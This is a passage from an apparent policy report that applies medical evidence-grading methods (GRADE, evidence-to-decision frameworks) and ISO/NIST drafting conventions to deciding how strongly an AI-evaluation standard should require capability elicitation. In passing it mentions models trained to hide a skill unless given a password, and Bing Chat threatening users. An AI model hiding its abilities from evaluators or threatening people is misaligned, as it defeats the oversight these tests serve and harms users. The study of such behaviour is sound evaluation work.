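If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 0.9, a failure leaves the odds unchanged, even though the procedure "works" nine times out of ten. The published studies report how often elicitation succeeds, but their results can't be used to estimate q₁ and q₀ separately because nobody knew beforehand what the models could do.

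Researchers could avoid this problem by using models whose abilities they already know, such as ones they have trained to hide a skill unless the user types a password. They would randomly assign evaluators to carry out elicitation or keep the default settings, then count the wrong reports in each group. If elicitation reduced wrong reports from 10 in 100 to 4 in 100, the researchers would need about 280 reports in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which would be a large study for this field but a small one for medicine.

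The evidence on false alarms is no better. The leaked scaffold and the 999 submissions show how a score can rise without a matching rise in ability, but nobody has measured how often this leads to a wrong report.

The evidence on whether evaluations change decisions is weaker still. AISI says that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. That example is hypothetical, and no study has followed real assessments to see whether the extra testing changed them. An evaluation can only help if somebody acts on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received new findings about its AI agent every fortnight but changed the live version only three times in five months. The firm evaluated the whole deployment, so it had nothing to compare it with and couldn't estimate the value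 of the evaluations.

The evidence on cost is better, at least for cyber tasks. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550, excluding staff time. In the earlier hypothetical case, where elicitation catches 6 of 10 wrong reports, the clause would save money overall if a missed capability costs more than about $59,000. A serious cyber capability would likely cost more than that if missed, but it is doubtful whether elicitation would catch 6 in 10 wrong reports.

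| Outcome | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on some tests | Starace; McFadyen and colleagues | Moderate |
| Size of the gain on an unstudied test | The same, with Kapoor and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues | Low |
| Fewer wrong reports | AISI on cyber tasks | Very low |
| Few new false alarms | Faults noticed in studies of scores | Very low |
| Better decisions | One firm, with no comparison | Very low |

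The last three outcomes are the critical ones, so the overall certainty is very low. The panel should decide separately how firmly to word the clause. Another competent grader might rate the first row low, because most of the tests involved agents working through long tasks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agent evaluations from the scope of its advice on elicitation. GRADE requires graders to show where they used judgement, though Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the need for it.

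### The state of AI evaluation evidence

The elicitation studies are better than most. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, indicates the usual standard. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each measured what it claimed to. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers, and only about 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists poor measurement of the intended ability among the main limits of current testing. In GRADE's terms, a low score on a flawed benchmark is indirect evidence that a model lacks the ability, even if the evaluator ran the test perfectly.

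Evaluation results are also poorly reported. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation the researchers looked for. They collected much of this automatically, so some of the missing details may exist in papers that their software didn't capture, but a panel's evidence specialist would face the same difficulty.

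These gaps mean the panel can't use most of the public record as evidence for the elicitation clause. If a result doesn't state the settings, the panel can't tell whether the evaluator carried out elicitation, so it can't place the result on either side of the comparison. The panel also can't often check one source against another, because only one party had reported the result for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold.

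Even a complete report can leave unclear what its main number measures. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST reanalysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models could differ clearly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population, because estimates for the wider population have to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

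The model that solved 22 of 40 chemistry problems after elicitation had an accuracy of exactly 55 per cent on those problems. If they represent all problems of that kind, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 40 and 70 per cent. A report that a model lacks a capability is a claim about all such problems, so it needs to include that interval.

NIST's method also distinguishes consistent failures from occasional ones, which an average score cannot do. The models scored about 83 per cent on both word problems about tables and a test of logical arguments. On the table problems they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on the logic test their answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Extra attempts would probably help more on the logic test. A panel could use this analysis to limit the clause to tests where elicitation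 might change the result.

### Does GRADE suit AI?

An evaluator on the panel may object that GRADE was built for treatments and would rate almost all evidence in AI very low, so the grades wouldn't help the panel choose between clauses.

The objection is partly wrong, because GRADE also covers diagnosis and screening, which resemble capability testing more closely than drugs do. A more sensitive test doesn't automatically make patients healthier, since that depends on what someone does with the result. Capability scores raise the same problem, because their value depends on the decisions people make about safeguards. Guyatt and colleagues also say that GRADE is appropriate when the evidence is very weak, and that it can be applied to public health and health systems, where trials are often scarce.

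AI research has an advantage at the starting level because a researcher can give the same model the same task a hundred times and change one setting, which no doctor can do with a patient. Evidence on how elicitation affects scores could therefore reach moderate certainty within about a year of serious study. The very low ratings are for evidence on wrong reports, false alarms and decisions, where they seem accurate. A more lenient scale would hide the lack of studies.

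Parts of GRADE fit AI studies poorly, though. It treats an outdated study as indirect evidence, which works when treatments change over decades. Developers have already released stronger models than any in the three elicitation studies, so a strict grader would have to mark down nearly every AI study as soon as it was published. A panel could instead ask whether the effect has held across successive generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually achieved more at large budgets than older ones, which gives some reason to expect that elicitation will still matter for the next release. Publication bias is also harder to detect than in medicine. Medical reviewers look for a suspicious shortage of small trials with disappointing results, but three studies are too few to show a pattern, and companies can keep their internal tests private.

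The complaint that grading doesn't help a panel choose between clauses is stronger. If ten draft clauses are all rated very low, the panel needs to see the ratings for each outcome, because a clause with moderate evidence on scores and none on decisions is better supported than one with no evidence at all. The panel also needs to see the reasons for the ratings, because it can fix imprecision by paying for more runs, but indirectness calls for a different kind of study.

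### Two other ways to grade

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long had to describe uncertain science on which most of its experts agree. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They may then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

On these scales, the claim that elicitation can raise scores might get medium evidence and high agreement. The claim that it leads to fewer wrong reports would have limited evidence, but probably still high agreement on a panel of experienced evaluators. The separate ratings show where members agree more strongly than the studies support, which a GRADE rating alone doesn't show. But when authors combine the scales, wide agreement can raise confidence in a claim that hardly anyone has tested, even if several of the experts share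 an employer. The IPCC's evidence scale is also coarser than GRADE and has no fixed list of reasons for raising or lowering a rating.

NIST's AI 100-5, its 2024 plan for international work on AI standards, sorts topics by readiness in the same way as NIST's slides on the standards landscape. This is a sensible way to plan a committee's agenda, and much quicker than grading studies. But it can't settle the elicitation clause, because it puts all methods for testing AI in the top group. A rule that evaluators must record their settings and a rule that they must carry out elicitation therefore count as equally ready, though recording settings takes little effort and hardly needs a trial.

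A panel could use NIST's sorting to choose its topics and GRADE to rate the evidence for each clause. It could then print the level of agreement beside the rating, as the IPCC does, without merging the two. If the elicitation clause were marked "very low certainty, high agreement", readers would know that the members were relying mainly on their own experience.

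## Deciding how strong the recommendation should be

Even if the panel rates the evidence for the elicitation clause as very low certainty, it could make elicitation compulsory, advise it for some evaluators, confine it to trials or leave it out. To choose, the members have to weigh what elicitation might achieve against its cost, and decide who should bear the risk if they are wrong.

### From evidence to a decision

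Medical panels that use GRADE record this step on a form called the evidence-to-decision framework. Guyatt and colleagues set out its core in 2013. A panel weighs the good and bad consequences, its certainty about them, how much people's values differ, and the cost. A large net benefit and high certainty favour a strong recommendation. High cost favours a conditional one. So does doubt about what people want, because a single rule then suits fewer of them.

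Later versions have 11 criteria, as Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016) describe in *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*. The additions include whether the problem is a priority, whether the practice is feasible and acceptable, and how it affects equity. The panel writes its judgement, the research behind it and any local considerations beside each criterion. No formula turns these judgements into a recommendation, so two panels could fill in the form identically and still make recommendations of different strengths.

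Panels can read the same evidence and make different recommendations because their values differ. Two panels in one guideline project used a single trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel preferred clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes. The panel on diseased arteries elsewhere in the body preferred aspirin because it put more weight on avoiding a large expense. Guyatt and colleagues regard both recommendations as appropriate, since each panel stated its values. Values can also be stated as a ratio, as when the American College of Chest Physicians counted one stroke as equal to three serious gastrointestinal bleeds. An AI panel could similarly state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed capability.

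Panels using GRADE usually take the patient's perspective. *Core GRADE 7*, a 2025 restatement of the method, treats cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations that matter most from a population's perspective. A panel writing AI safety standards nearly always has to take the population's perspective, because the evaluator pays for the test and most of the benefit goes to people who will never read the report.

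On this form, the elicitation clause's benefit is possibly large but has very low certainty. Its harms are false alarms and perhaps a false sense of security. The cost is trivial for a leading developer but not for a small university group. Feasibility depends on whether members can agree what "carry out" means. Most of these entries point towards a conditional recommendation.

There is little evidence that the form leads to better recommendations. Neumann and colleagues tried it in 15 guideline panels and collected feedback from the ten evidence specialists who led them. Most of the feedback was positive, but in six panels the members had trouble judging the size of benefits and harms consistently. Three panels without health economists struggled to compare cost with benefit, while the only panel that had economists found the cost questions superficial. All ten specialists belonged to the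 group that develops GRADE, and the study had no comparison panels. An AI panel can still use the form to show its reasoning, which requires less evidence than claiming that the form improves recommendations.

### The available answers

A panel using GRADE makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice. Taking folate before and during pregnancy warrants a strong recommendation because it prevents serious birth defects, costs little and has no proven side effects. A panel makes a conditional recommendation when it believes that most informed people would follow the advice but a substantial number would not. For example, most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy after surgery, but some would decide that a small gain in survival doesn't justify the side effects. A panel can also make either kind of recommendation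 against a practice.

Governments and insurers can turn a strong recommendation into policy and measure people's performance against it. Guyatt and colleagues consider this inappropriate for a conditional recommendation, unless the measure is whether people made an informed choice. So if the panel recommends elicitation conditionally, an auditor could check that an evaluator who left it out had considered it and given a reason, but should not fail the evaluator for the omission. Buyers who copy standards into contracts may well ignore this distinction.

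A recommendation's strength also differs from its priority. A British guideline on hip fractures recommended a particular surgical nail but gave the recommendation low priority because most surgeons already used it. If the largest AI developers already do elicitation well, even a strong clause requiring it would change little there.

A panel can also recommend using a practice only in research. Guyatt and colleagues set three conditions for doing so: the evidence is too weak to support general use, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research would be worth its cost. Premature advice once led doctors to give pregnant women diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and the drug caused cancers and infertility in some of their children. Early advice can also lead hospitals to buy equipment they can't return, as happened with continuous monitoring of the baby's heart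 in low-risk births.

Elicitation seems to meet all three conditions for an only-in-research recommendation, but it would be odd to keep it out of ordinary evaluations when it is fairly cheap and experienced evaluators already rely on it. That recommendation would suit a more expensive idea better, such as making every evaluator build a secure laboratory for retraining models.

The panel may also make no recommendation. GRADE discourages this, because readers still have to act and most of them will know less about the evidence than the panel does. If a panel does decline, it should say whether the evidence was too weak or the benefits and harms were too closely balanced. This is easy to forget in a technical standard. If the standard doesn't mention elicitation, for example, a reader can't tell whether the members rejected it, failed to agree on it or never discussed it.

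### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, and hormone replacement therapy shows why. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it protected women's hearts after the menopause, and many doctors took panels' advice to use it as a strong recommendation. Randomised trials then showed that it did not protect the heart, at least in women well past the menopause. They also confirmed that it increased breast cancer, for which the earlier evidence had been equally weak.

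There are five exceptions. According to Guyatt and colleagues, in all five the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for the guideline-writing software MAGICapp, reproduces a table by Guyatt that gives the direction of the recommendation in each case. Only one of the five supports adopting a practice because it might help.

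That exception is for life-threatening situations. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian flu, although much of the evidence came from seasonal flu, because avian flu killed many patients and doctors had no effective alternative. A similar AI standard might require developers to cut off an account when they have good reason to think its owner is using a model in an ongoing attack.

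Supporters of the elicitation clause will want to use this exception too, since a missed weapons capability could lead to deaths. But a doctor treating avian flu knows that the patient is gravely ill, whereas an evaluator usually doesn't know at the start whether the model is dangerous. The exception might cover a narrower clause for models that came close to a dangerous threshold in earlier tests, but it can't cover one that applies equally to harmless abilities such as writing sonnets.

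A panel may strongly advise against a practice when its benefit is uncertain but its harm or very high cost is certain. Whole-body scans of healthy people may or may not reduce cancer deaths, but they certainly produce false alarms and use scarce resources. An AI panel could likewise strongly advise against very large computing budgets for tests where extra spending has barely changed the score, as McFadyen and colleagues found with one medical benchmark.

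In other cases, weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, but good evidence shows that one does less harm. For an early, slow-growing stomach lymphoma, doctors can either treat the underlying bacterial infection with drugs or use radiation or surgery. The drugs do less damage, and patients who don't respond can still have the harsher treatment later, so a panel can strongly recommend starting with drugs. A similar choice comes up in testing AI models for weapons-related abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this testing may require prompting a model to engage in dangerous activities. If harmless stand-in tasks seem to reveal the abilities about as well, a panel could strongly recommend trying those first.

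In the reverse case, the panel is sure that two options are equally beneficial but only suspects that one is more harmful. Several drugs lower blood pressure equally well in pregnancy, and panels strongly advise against the ones that weak evidence links to harm. This is probably the easiest exception for an AI panel to use, because researchers can establish that the benefits are equal by running the same model on the same tasks under both conditions. If an agent gets the same scores in an isolated environment as on the open internet, the panel can forbid open access without waiting for an accident.

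The remaining exception is for possible catastrophe. Testosterone improves bone density and muscle strength in men who lack it, but weak evidence suggests that it may worsen prostate cancer. A panel of endocrinologists therefore advised strongly against it for men who have or may have that disease. Many arguments about AI safety take this form. Published weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model, can't be recalled, so a panel could strongly advise developers not to publish them when tests can't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

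Rewording the elicitation clause as a prohibition would not bring it under this last exception. If it read "an evaluator shall not report that a model lacks a capability without first carrying out elicitation", the evaluator's duties would be the same. Advice against testosterone is safe because the alternative, leaving the man untreated, has familiar consequences. Here the alternative is elicitation, and nobody has measured its effect on wrong reports or false alarms.

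The exception does support the less burdensome alternative of banning the word "lacks", because the ban would do little harm if it proved pointless.

### When a mandate does better than advice

Outside these exceptions, much depends on how unevenly the benefits fall. Suppose 100 evaluators could adopt a practice that costs each of them 1 unit. If it works, 20 of them gain 10 units each and the other 80 gain 2 each. If it doesn't, nobody gains anything. With p as the chance that it works, a mandate that everyone obeys is worth, on average,

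p × (20 × 10 + 80 × 2) − 100 = 360p − 100.

A conditional recommendation that only the 20 follow is worth

p × (20 × 10) − 20 = 200p − 20.

If p is 0.3, the mandate yields 8 units in total and the conditional recommendation 40. If p is 0.9, they yield 224 and 160. The two are equal at 0.5, the point at which the other 80 evaluators just recover their costs. A panel that asked only whether a mandate was better than nothing would impose one at 0.3 and give up 32 units. (GRADE's levels don't translate into values of p, so the panel would have to estimate p separately and explain how.)

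The example assumes that the 20 evaluators who would gain most know who they are. If the advice reached 20 evaluators at random, it would yield only 1.6 units at 0.3, less than the mandate. A panel that makes a conditional recommendation therefore has to specify whom it is for, or the recommendation loses much of its advantage.

The calculation also assumes that the other 80 ignore the advice even when following it would benefit them. At 0.9, each would gain 0.8 units on average by following it, and if they all did, the conditional recommendation would also yield 224 units. As long as evaluators receive all the benefits themselves, a mandate can beat well-targeted advice only by overcoming ignorance or inertia. The calculation also makes the mandate look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of enforcement and assumes that people who comply grudgingly do the work properly.

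Harm to third parties changes the result much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have too little incentive to reduce risks that fall on other people. Suppose that each evaluator who uses the practice also saves outsiders 5 units if it works:

| Chance that it works | Mandate | Conditional | Mandate, counting outsiders | Conditional, counting outsiders |
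|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 40 | 158 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 330 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 224 | 160 | 674 | 250 |

The mandate is now better whenever the chance of success is above one in seven. The 80 evaluators who gain little have no reason of their own to adopt the practice when that chance is 0.3, but outsiders need them to adopt it.

But a practice that fails can also hurt outsiders. A report that mentions elicitation may reassure readers more than one that doesn't, even if the elicitation was useless. If each use of a failed practice harms outsiders by 3 units, the mandate at 0.3 becomes a loss of 52 units, while the conditional recommendation still gains 28. A panel that cites harm to outsiders as its reason for a mandate should therefore also estimate the harm to them when the practice fails.

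A panel can use the same numbers to calculate what a study would be worth. In the original example, without outsiders, a panel that could learn for certain whether the practice works would mandate it if it does and drop it if it doesn't. At a 0.3 probability that it works, that is worth 78 units on average, against 40 for the conditional recommendation, so the panel should be willing to give up as much as 38 units for the answer. At 0.9, the answer is worth only 10 units. The uncertainty that counts against a mandate is therefore also a reason to fund research, provided the result arrives before the models change.

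### Acting before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it finds limited evidence on whether current risk management practices work in the real world.

Gordon Guyatt and Benjamin Djulbegovic, two of the researchers behind GRADE, want the strength of a recommendation to depend on the certainty of the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) likewise generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and makes those based on less certain evidence conditional, except in special circumstances.

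The best argument against making strong recommendations on weak evidence is their effect after publication. Doctors spend less time discussing a strong recommendation with patients, and officials start to enforce it. When the evidence is weak, sensible people who have seen it will make different choices, and the panel would be overruling them without knowing much more than they do. Premature advice can also make research harder by discouraging people from joining a trial. This worry is weaker in AI, since a researcher can always rerun a model at its default settings. But if every evaluator had to carry out elicitation, nobody could compare real reports from evaluators who did it with those from evaluators who didn't.

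Some doctors find GRADE too lenient. *Use of Novel Strategies to Develop Guidelines for Management of Pyogenic Osteomyelitis*, written by a group that formed on Twitter, rejects GRADE, mainly because it allows the strength of a recommendation to differ from the strength of the evidence. The group makes a clear recommendation only when it has a sound randomised trial and at least one other controlled study that agrees. Otherwise it describes the choices, though it may still advise against routine use of unproven care. An AI safety standard written under this rule would contain very few requirements.

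Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased as well as thin. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Diffuse harms and unprecedented disasters also leave little data to study in advance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. A panel that weakens its recommendation against a practice because nobody has published data on it may reward companies for keeping their data private.

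This argument is strong where developers hold the missing data, but its historical examples are selective. Casper and colleagues pick cases in which the early warnings were right, not ones like hormone therapy and diethylstilbestrol, where early action did harm. They also distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, reporting incidents and having independent parties assess risks and publish their methods.

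Part of their criticism targets a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones too vague to act on and pointed out that it didn't list the company ties of five of the 17. Several of the 17 have since declared such ties in print. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring in the same article, so they were not simply asking governments to wait.

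On this third view, rules should first require the tests and disclosures that produce evidence. Developers would test models before release and state who paid the evaluators and how much time and access the evaluators had. The law would protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. Officials could also agree beforehand which findings would trigger which rules, so people who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still settle what to do if it does. Such rules are fairly cheap and remain useful whichever risks turn out to be real.

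*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for more transparency and evidence-generating reporting from leading developers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the idea to capability tests, arguing that a developer should publish each result as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation methods behind it, because someone with better tools may always get more out of the model than the developer did.

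But disclosure has weaknesses too. It doesn't protect anyone who is harmed before somebody acts on the information. Evaluators who choose elicitation probably differ from those who don't, so even perfect records of their reports would be only observational evidence. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that internal documents can help the other side in court, and conclude that voluntary transparency isn't enough.

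All three camps could probably agree to make evaluators disclose their settings. They disagree about requirements that are expensive but might prevent severe harm. Guyatt and Djulbegovic would normally leave the choice to users until someone shows that the benefits outweigh the costs. Casper and colleagues would put more of the burden on the developer. But their claim that process rules often have no substantial downside rests on examples such as registration, where the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork. Elicitation takes more work than registration and can produce false alarms, so it falls between the rules Casper and colleagues would adopt at once and those they would let a government postpone.

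### Choosing a strength for the elicitation clause

Guyatt and Djulbegovic's approach leads to a conditional recommendation because the overall certainty is very low and the clause as drafted doesn't fit any of the five exceptions. The panel would say whom the advice is for, perhaps evaluators who test for severe dangers on computing budgets at the low end of the usual range. Others could skip elicitation and say why.

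Casper and colleagues don't discuss a clause like this one, but their argument supports a strong recommendation where a missed capability could cause severe harm. The clause is a process rule, since it governs how an evaluator reaches a conclusion, and outsiders would suffer most from a mistake. They would presumably leave the choice of technique open, since they propose requiring risk assessments and reports on methods without prescribing a method. For a test of ordinary abilities, their argument gives little reason for more than a conditional recommendation.

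Bommasani's position supports a strong recommendation to disclose settings and a conditional one to carry out elicitation, at least until trial results are available. Disclosure would fill a gap, because Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2 per cent of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, stated whether the reasoning was switched on. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist that a panel could adapt. The panel could also decide now to make elicitation compulsory if a randomised trial shows that it halves wrong reports without a large rise in false alarms, and to drop the clause if the trial finds no useful effect.

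This last approach seems the best fit for most evaluations, with one addition for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends elicitation before these models are released, because the developer will have no control afterwards. A panel could strongly advise developers not to publish weights if their only basis for doing so is a dangerous-capability test done without elicitation. This advice fits the exception for possible catastrophe, because a developer who objects to the cost of elicitation can keep the weights private, which has well-understood consequences.

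## Putting the strength into words

Once a panel has decided how firmly to recommend elicitation, it can express that strength through a small set of standard verbs and its choice among several types of document. It can use either to soften its recommendation of a practice with little evidence behind it. But a reader can't tell from the weaker wording whether the panel lacked studies, lacked votes or thought the practice unimportant.

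### Shall, should, may and can

In Part 2 of their Directives, ISO/IEC (2021) assign one main verb to each kind of statement:

| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement. Anyone who departs from it can't claim to conform to the document | The evaluator shall record the computing budget. |
| should | A recommendation. The committee thinks this course particularly suitable but doesn't exclude others | The evaluator should try more than one scaffold. |
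| may | A permission | The evaluator may use an automated grader. |
| can | A possibility or an ability | A small budget can hide what a model is able to do. |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law | Evaluators in the EU must have a legal basis for using personal data. |

Standards use "must" only for obligations that already exist, though most English speakers would take it for the strongest word on the list. Commands such as "Run each task five times" are also easy to misread. They count as requirements, and test methods are full of them, so a standard on AI testing may contain many more requirements than a search for "shall" would find.

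ISO/IEC allow a requirement only if someone can verify it objectively, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The elicitation clause would fail this test as drafted, because an auditor can't check whether an evaluator "carried out capability elicitation". An auditor can check whether the evaluator used two scaffolds and ten times the default budget. The rule doesn't cover recommendations, so a committee that can't agree on a definition can keep the vague wording and change "shall" to "should" for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

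ISO/IEC also prefer requirements that state a result over ones that prescribe a method. For example, a standard for tables should set the load a table has to bear, not demand four wooden legs. An elicitation clause written this way might require a procedure to find a hidden ability in at least nine of ten models known to have it, and to raise a false alarm on no more than one in ten models known to lack it. Evaluators could then choose their own techniques, and the panel would learn the two error rates that the published studies leave out. But someone would first have to build these test models and then maintain them, and ISO/IEC warn that performance requirements can lead to long and expensive tests.

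In KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of a German commission on occupational safety and standards, the standards experts Sonja Miesner and Corrado Mattiuzzo argue against using "should" in most standards. They say users need to know exactly what they have to do to conform, so a committee should decide whether a provision is necessary and consider dropping it if it isn't. They have the same doubts about informative annexes, which hold supporting material. A user can ignore such an annex and still conform, but a judge might decide that a professional knew of the advice and ought to have followed it.

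Their argument works well for something like a machine guard, where engineers can usually say whether a machine needs one. For elicitation, it would force the panel to either require it or not mention it, when advice aimed at the right evaluators may work better than either. The warning about courts applies more easily to AI. Even if the panel moves the elicitation clause to an informative annex, evaluators who skip it may still have to explain why after an accident.

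### Standard, specification or report

A committee can also express doubt through the type of document it publishes. In Part 1 of the Directives, ISO/IEC (2026) set out these options:

| Document | When a committee uses it | Can it contain requirements? | Votes needed from participating countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | It has reached consensus on the subject | Yes | Two-thirds in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
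| Technical Specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard has failed | Yes | Two-thirds in favour |
| Publicly Available Specification | The market needs something urgently | Yes | A simple majority |
| Technical Report | It wants to publish information, such as a survey | No, and no recommendations either | A simple majority |

A Technical Specification seems like the right place for the elicitation clause, because the subject is still unsettled. ISO/IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, so one could define elicitation by the computing budget and another by the number of techniques, and evaluators could learn which definition works better in practice.

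But the label also covers documents that didn't get enough votes. Suppose 30 participating countries vote on a draft standard, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft fails because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. The committee can then recast it as a Technical Specification, and the same 21 votes would be enough to publish it. The nine opponents may have objected to the evidence, the cost or a rival's technology, but the label is the same in each case. If two of them had changed their minds, the untested clause would have become part of a full International Standard.

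The type of document doesn't restrict the verbs much either. A Technical Specification can use "shall" on every page, and an International Standard can consist mostly of recommendations. A Publicly Available Specification can contain requirements that barely half the voting countries support, but after six years at most, the committee has to convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

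Technical Reports are the exception, because they can't contain requirements or recommendations. Miesner and Mattiuzzo suggested using "should" in them, but the current rules no longer allow it. A committee may still publish one to explain the reasons for specific requirements in a related standard, so an AI panel could include its full table of evidence ratings there. ISO/IEC let committees explain why they included a provision but don't require them to, and if nobody volunteers to write up the reasons, readers have only the provision's verb, such as "shall" or "should", to go on.

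### NIST's draft and the comments on it

NIST can use other labels because ISO's drafting rules don't bind it. In the draft of AI 800-2, it marked some practices as "emerging" and asked commenters to help distinguish these from existing best practices. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. NIST had announced that it did not plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders mostly have to rely on letters the senders posted themselves.

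Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for stronger wording that would make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts at each task as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton group had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs.

Arithmetic is enough to show, without a trial, that a single run can't measure how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each score 70 per cent on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. Their scores on one run look the same, but over five runs the first agent will solve 70 tasks every time and the second only about 17. A company needs this information to decide which jobs it can safely hand over.

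The case for a general requirement is weaker. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, and an evaluator who only wants the average score would often do better to spend the money on more tasks. The researchers also describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Their evidence better supports a "shall" for reports that make claims about reliability and a "should" for the rest.

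The letter also shows that readers can learn little about the evidence for a practice from the word "emerging". NIST had applied it to the release of transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. The researchers support this practice and have a good example. Transcripts from a customer-service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which nobody could have learned from the final scores. So a new practice can have a better argument behind it than an established one, which may be only a habit.

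Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), asked for stronger wording on a different subject. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they urged NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit requirement. The alliance had tried the draft guidance on language models that recommend houses to buyers. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

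The groups also argue that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect the discrimination they worry about, and they ask NIST to support the development of new ones. This means they are asking for a requirement before evaluators have a good way to meet it. Their better argument is legal, since housing discrimination is illegal in the United States regardless of any findings about benchmarks. In ISO's vocabulary, this legal obligation is a "must". It justifies looking for discrimination but doesn't establish which test will find it.

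Neither letter sorts NIST's practices into emerging and existing ones, although NIST had asked for this. In each letter, the authors concentrate on the subject they know and ask for firmer language there, as most experts probably would. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version or a public response, and other bodies were still citing the January draft in July.

### From consensus to best practice

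One of those bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, wrote two documents in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the earlier one, a list of eight points members agreed on after a meeting in San Diego. Evaluations should have clear objectives, transparent methods, quality checks and separate reports. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists. Evaluators should also match the test conditions to the purpose, strengthen the validity of the results and consider different languages and cultures.

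These are easy points to agree on, because they commit nobody to a particular method. The harder matters ended up among the five open questions:

- whether evaluations should start from a theory of how harm could occur
- what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short
- how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as models

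Members agreed that a report should describe the elicitation an evaluator carried out, but they didn't know which elicitation measures should take priority.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus". By July the Network had published detailed instructions under the title "Best Practice". It had not settled the question of priorities, and it left open which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first. It had, however, written about thirty "should" statements into its section on elicitation. Six of them show what kind of support the Network cites:

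| Instruction to evaluators | What the Network cites for it |
|---|---|
| Tune prompts on different data from the data used for the final score | Another guideline: AISI's elicitation protocol |
| Record which settings they tried and discarded, and why | Nothing |
| Report the reasoning effort along with the results | A study on a related point: AISI's work on cyber tasks |
| Document whether the model's safeguards were on, and justify the choice | Nothing |
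| Check an AI grader's output against human judgements | Another guideline on a related point: Singapore's starter kit for testing |
| Where possible, calculate how many test items they need for a reliable result | Nothing |

The sample is small and the author chose it by hand, so it can't show what share of the Network's advice rests on studies. The table also leaves out general references to other documents. Each list these instructions come from opens with a reference to NIST's draft for more detail, and two also mention a post by AISI.

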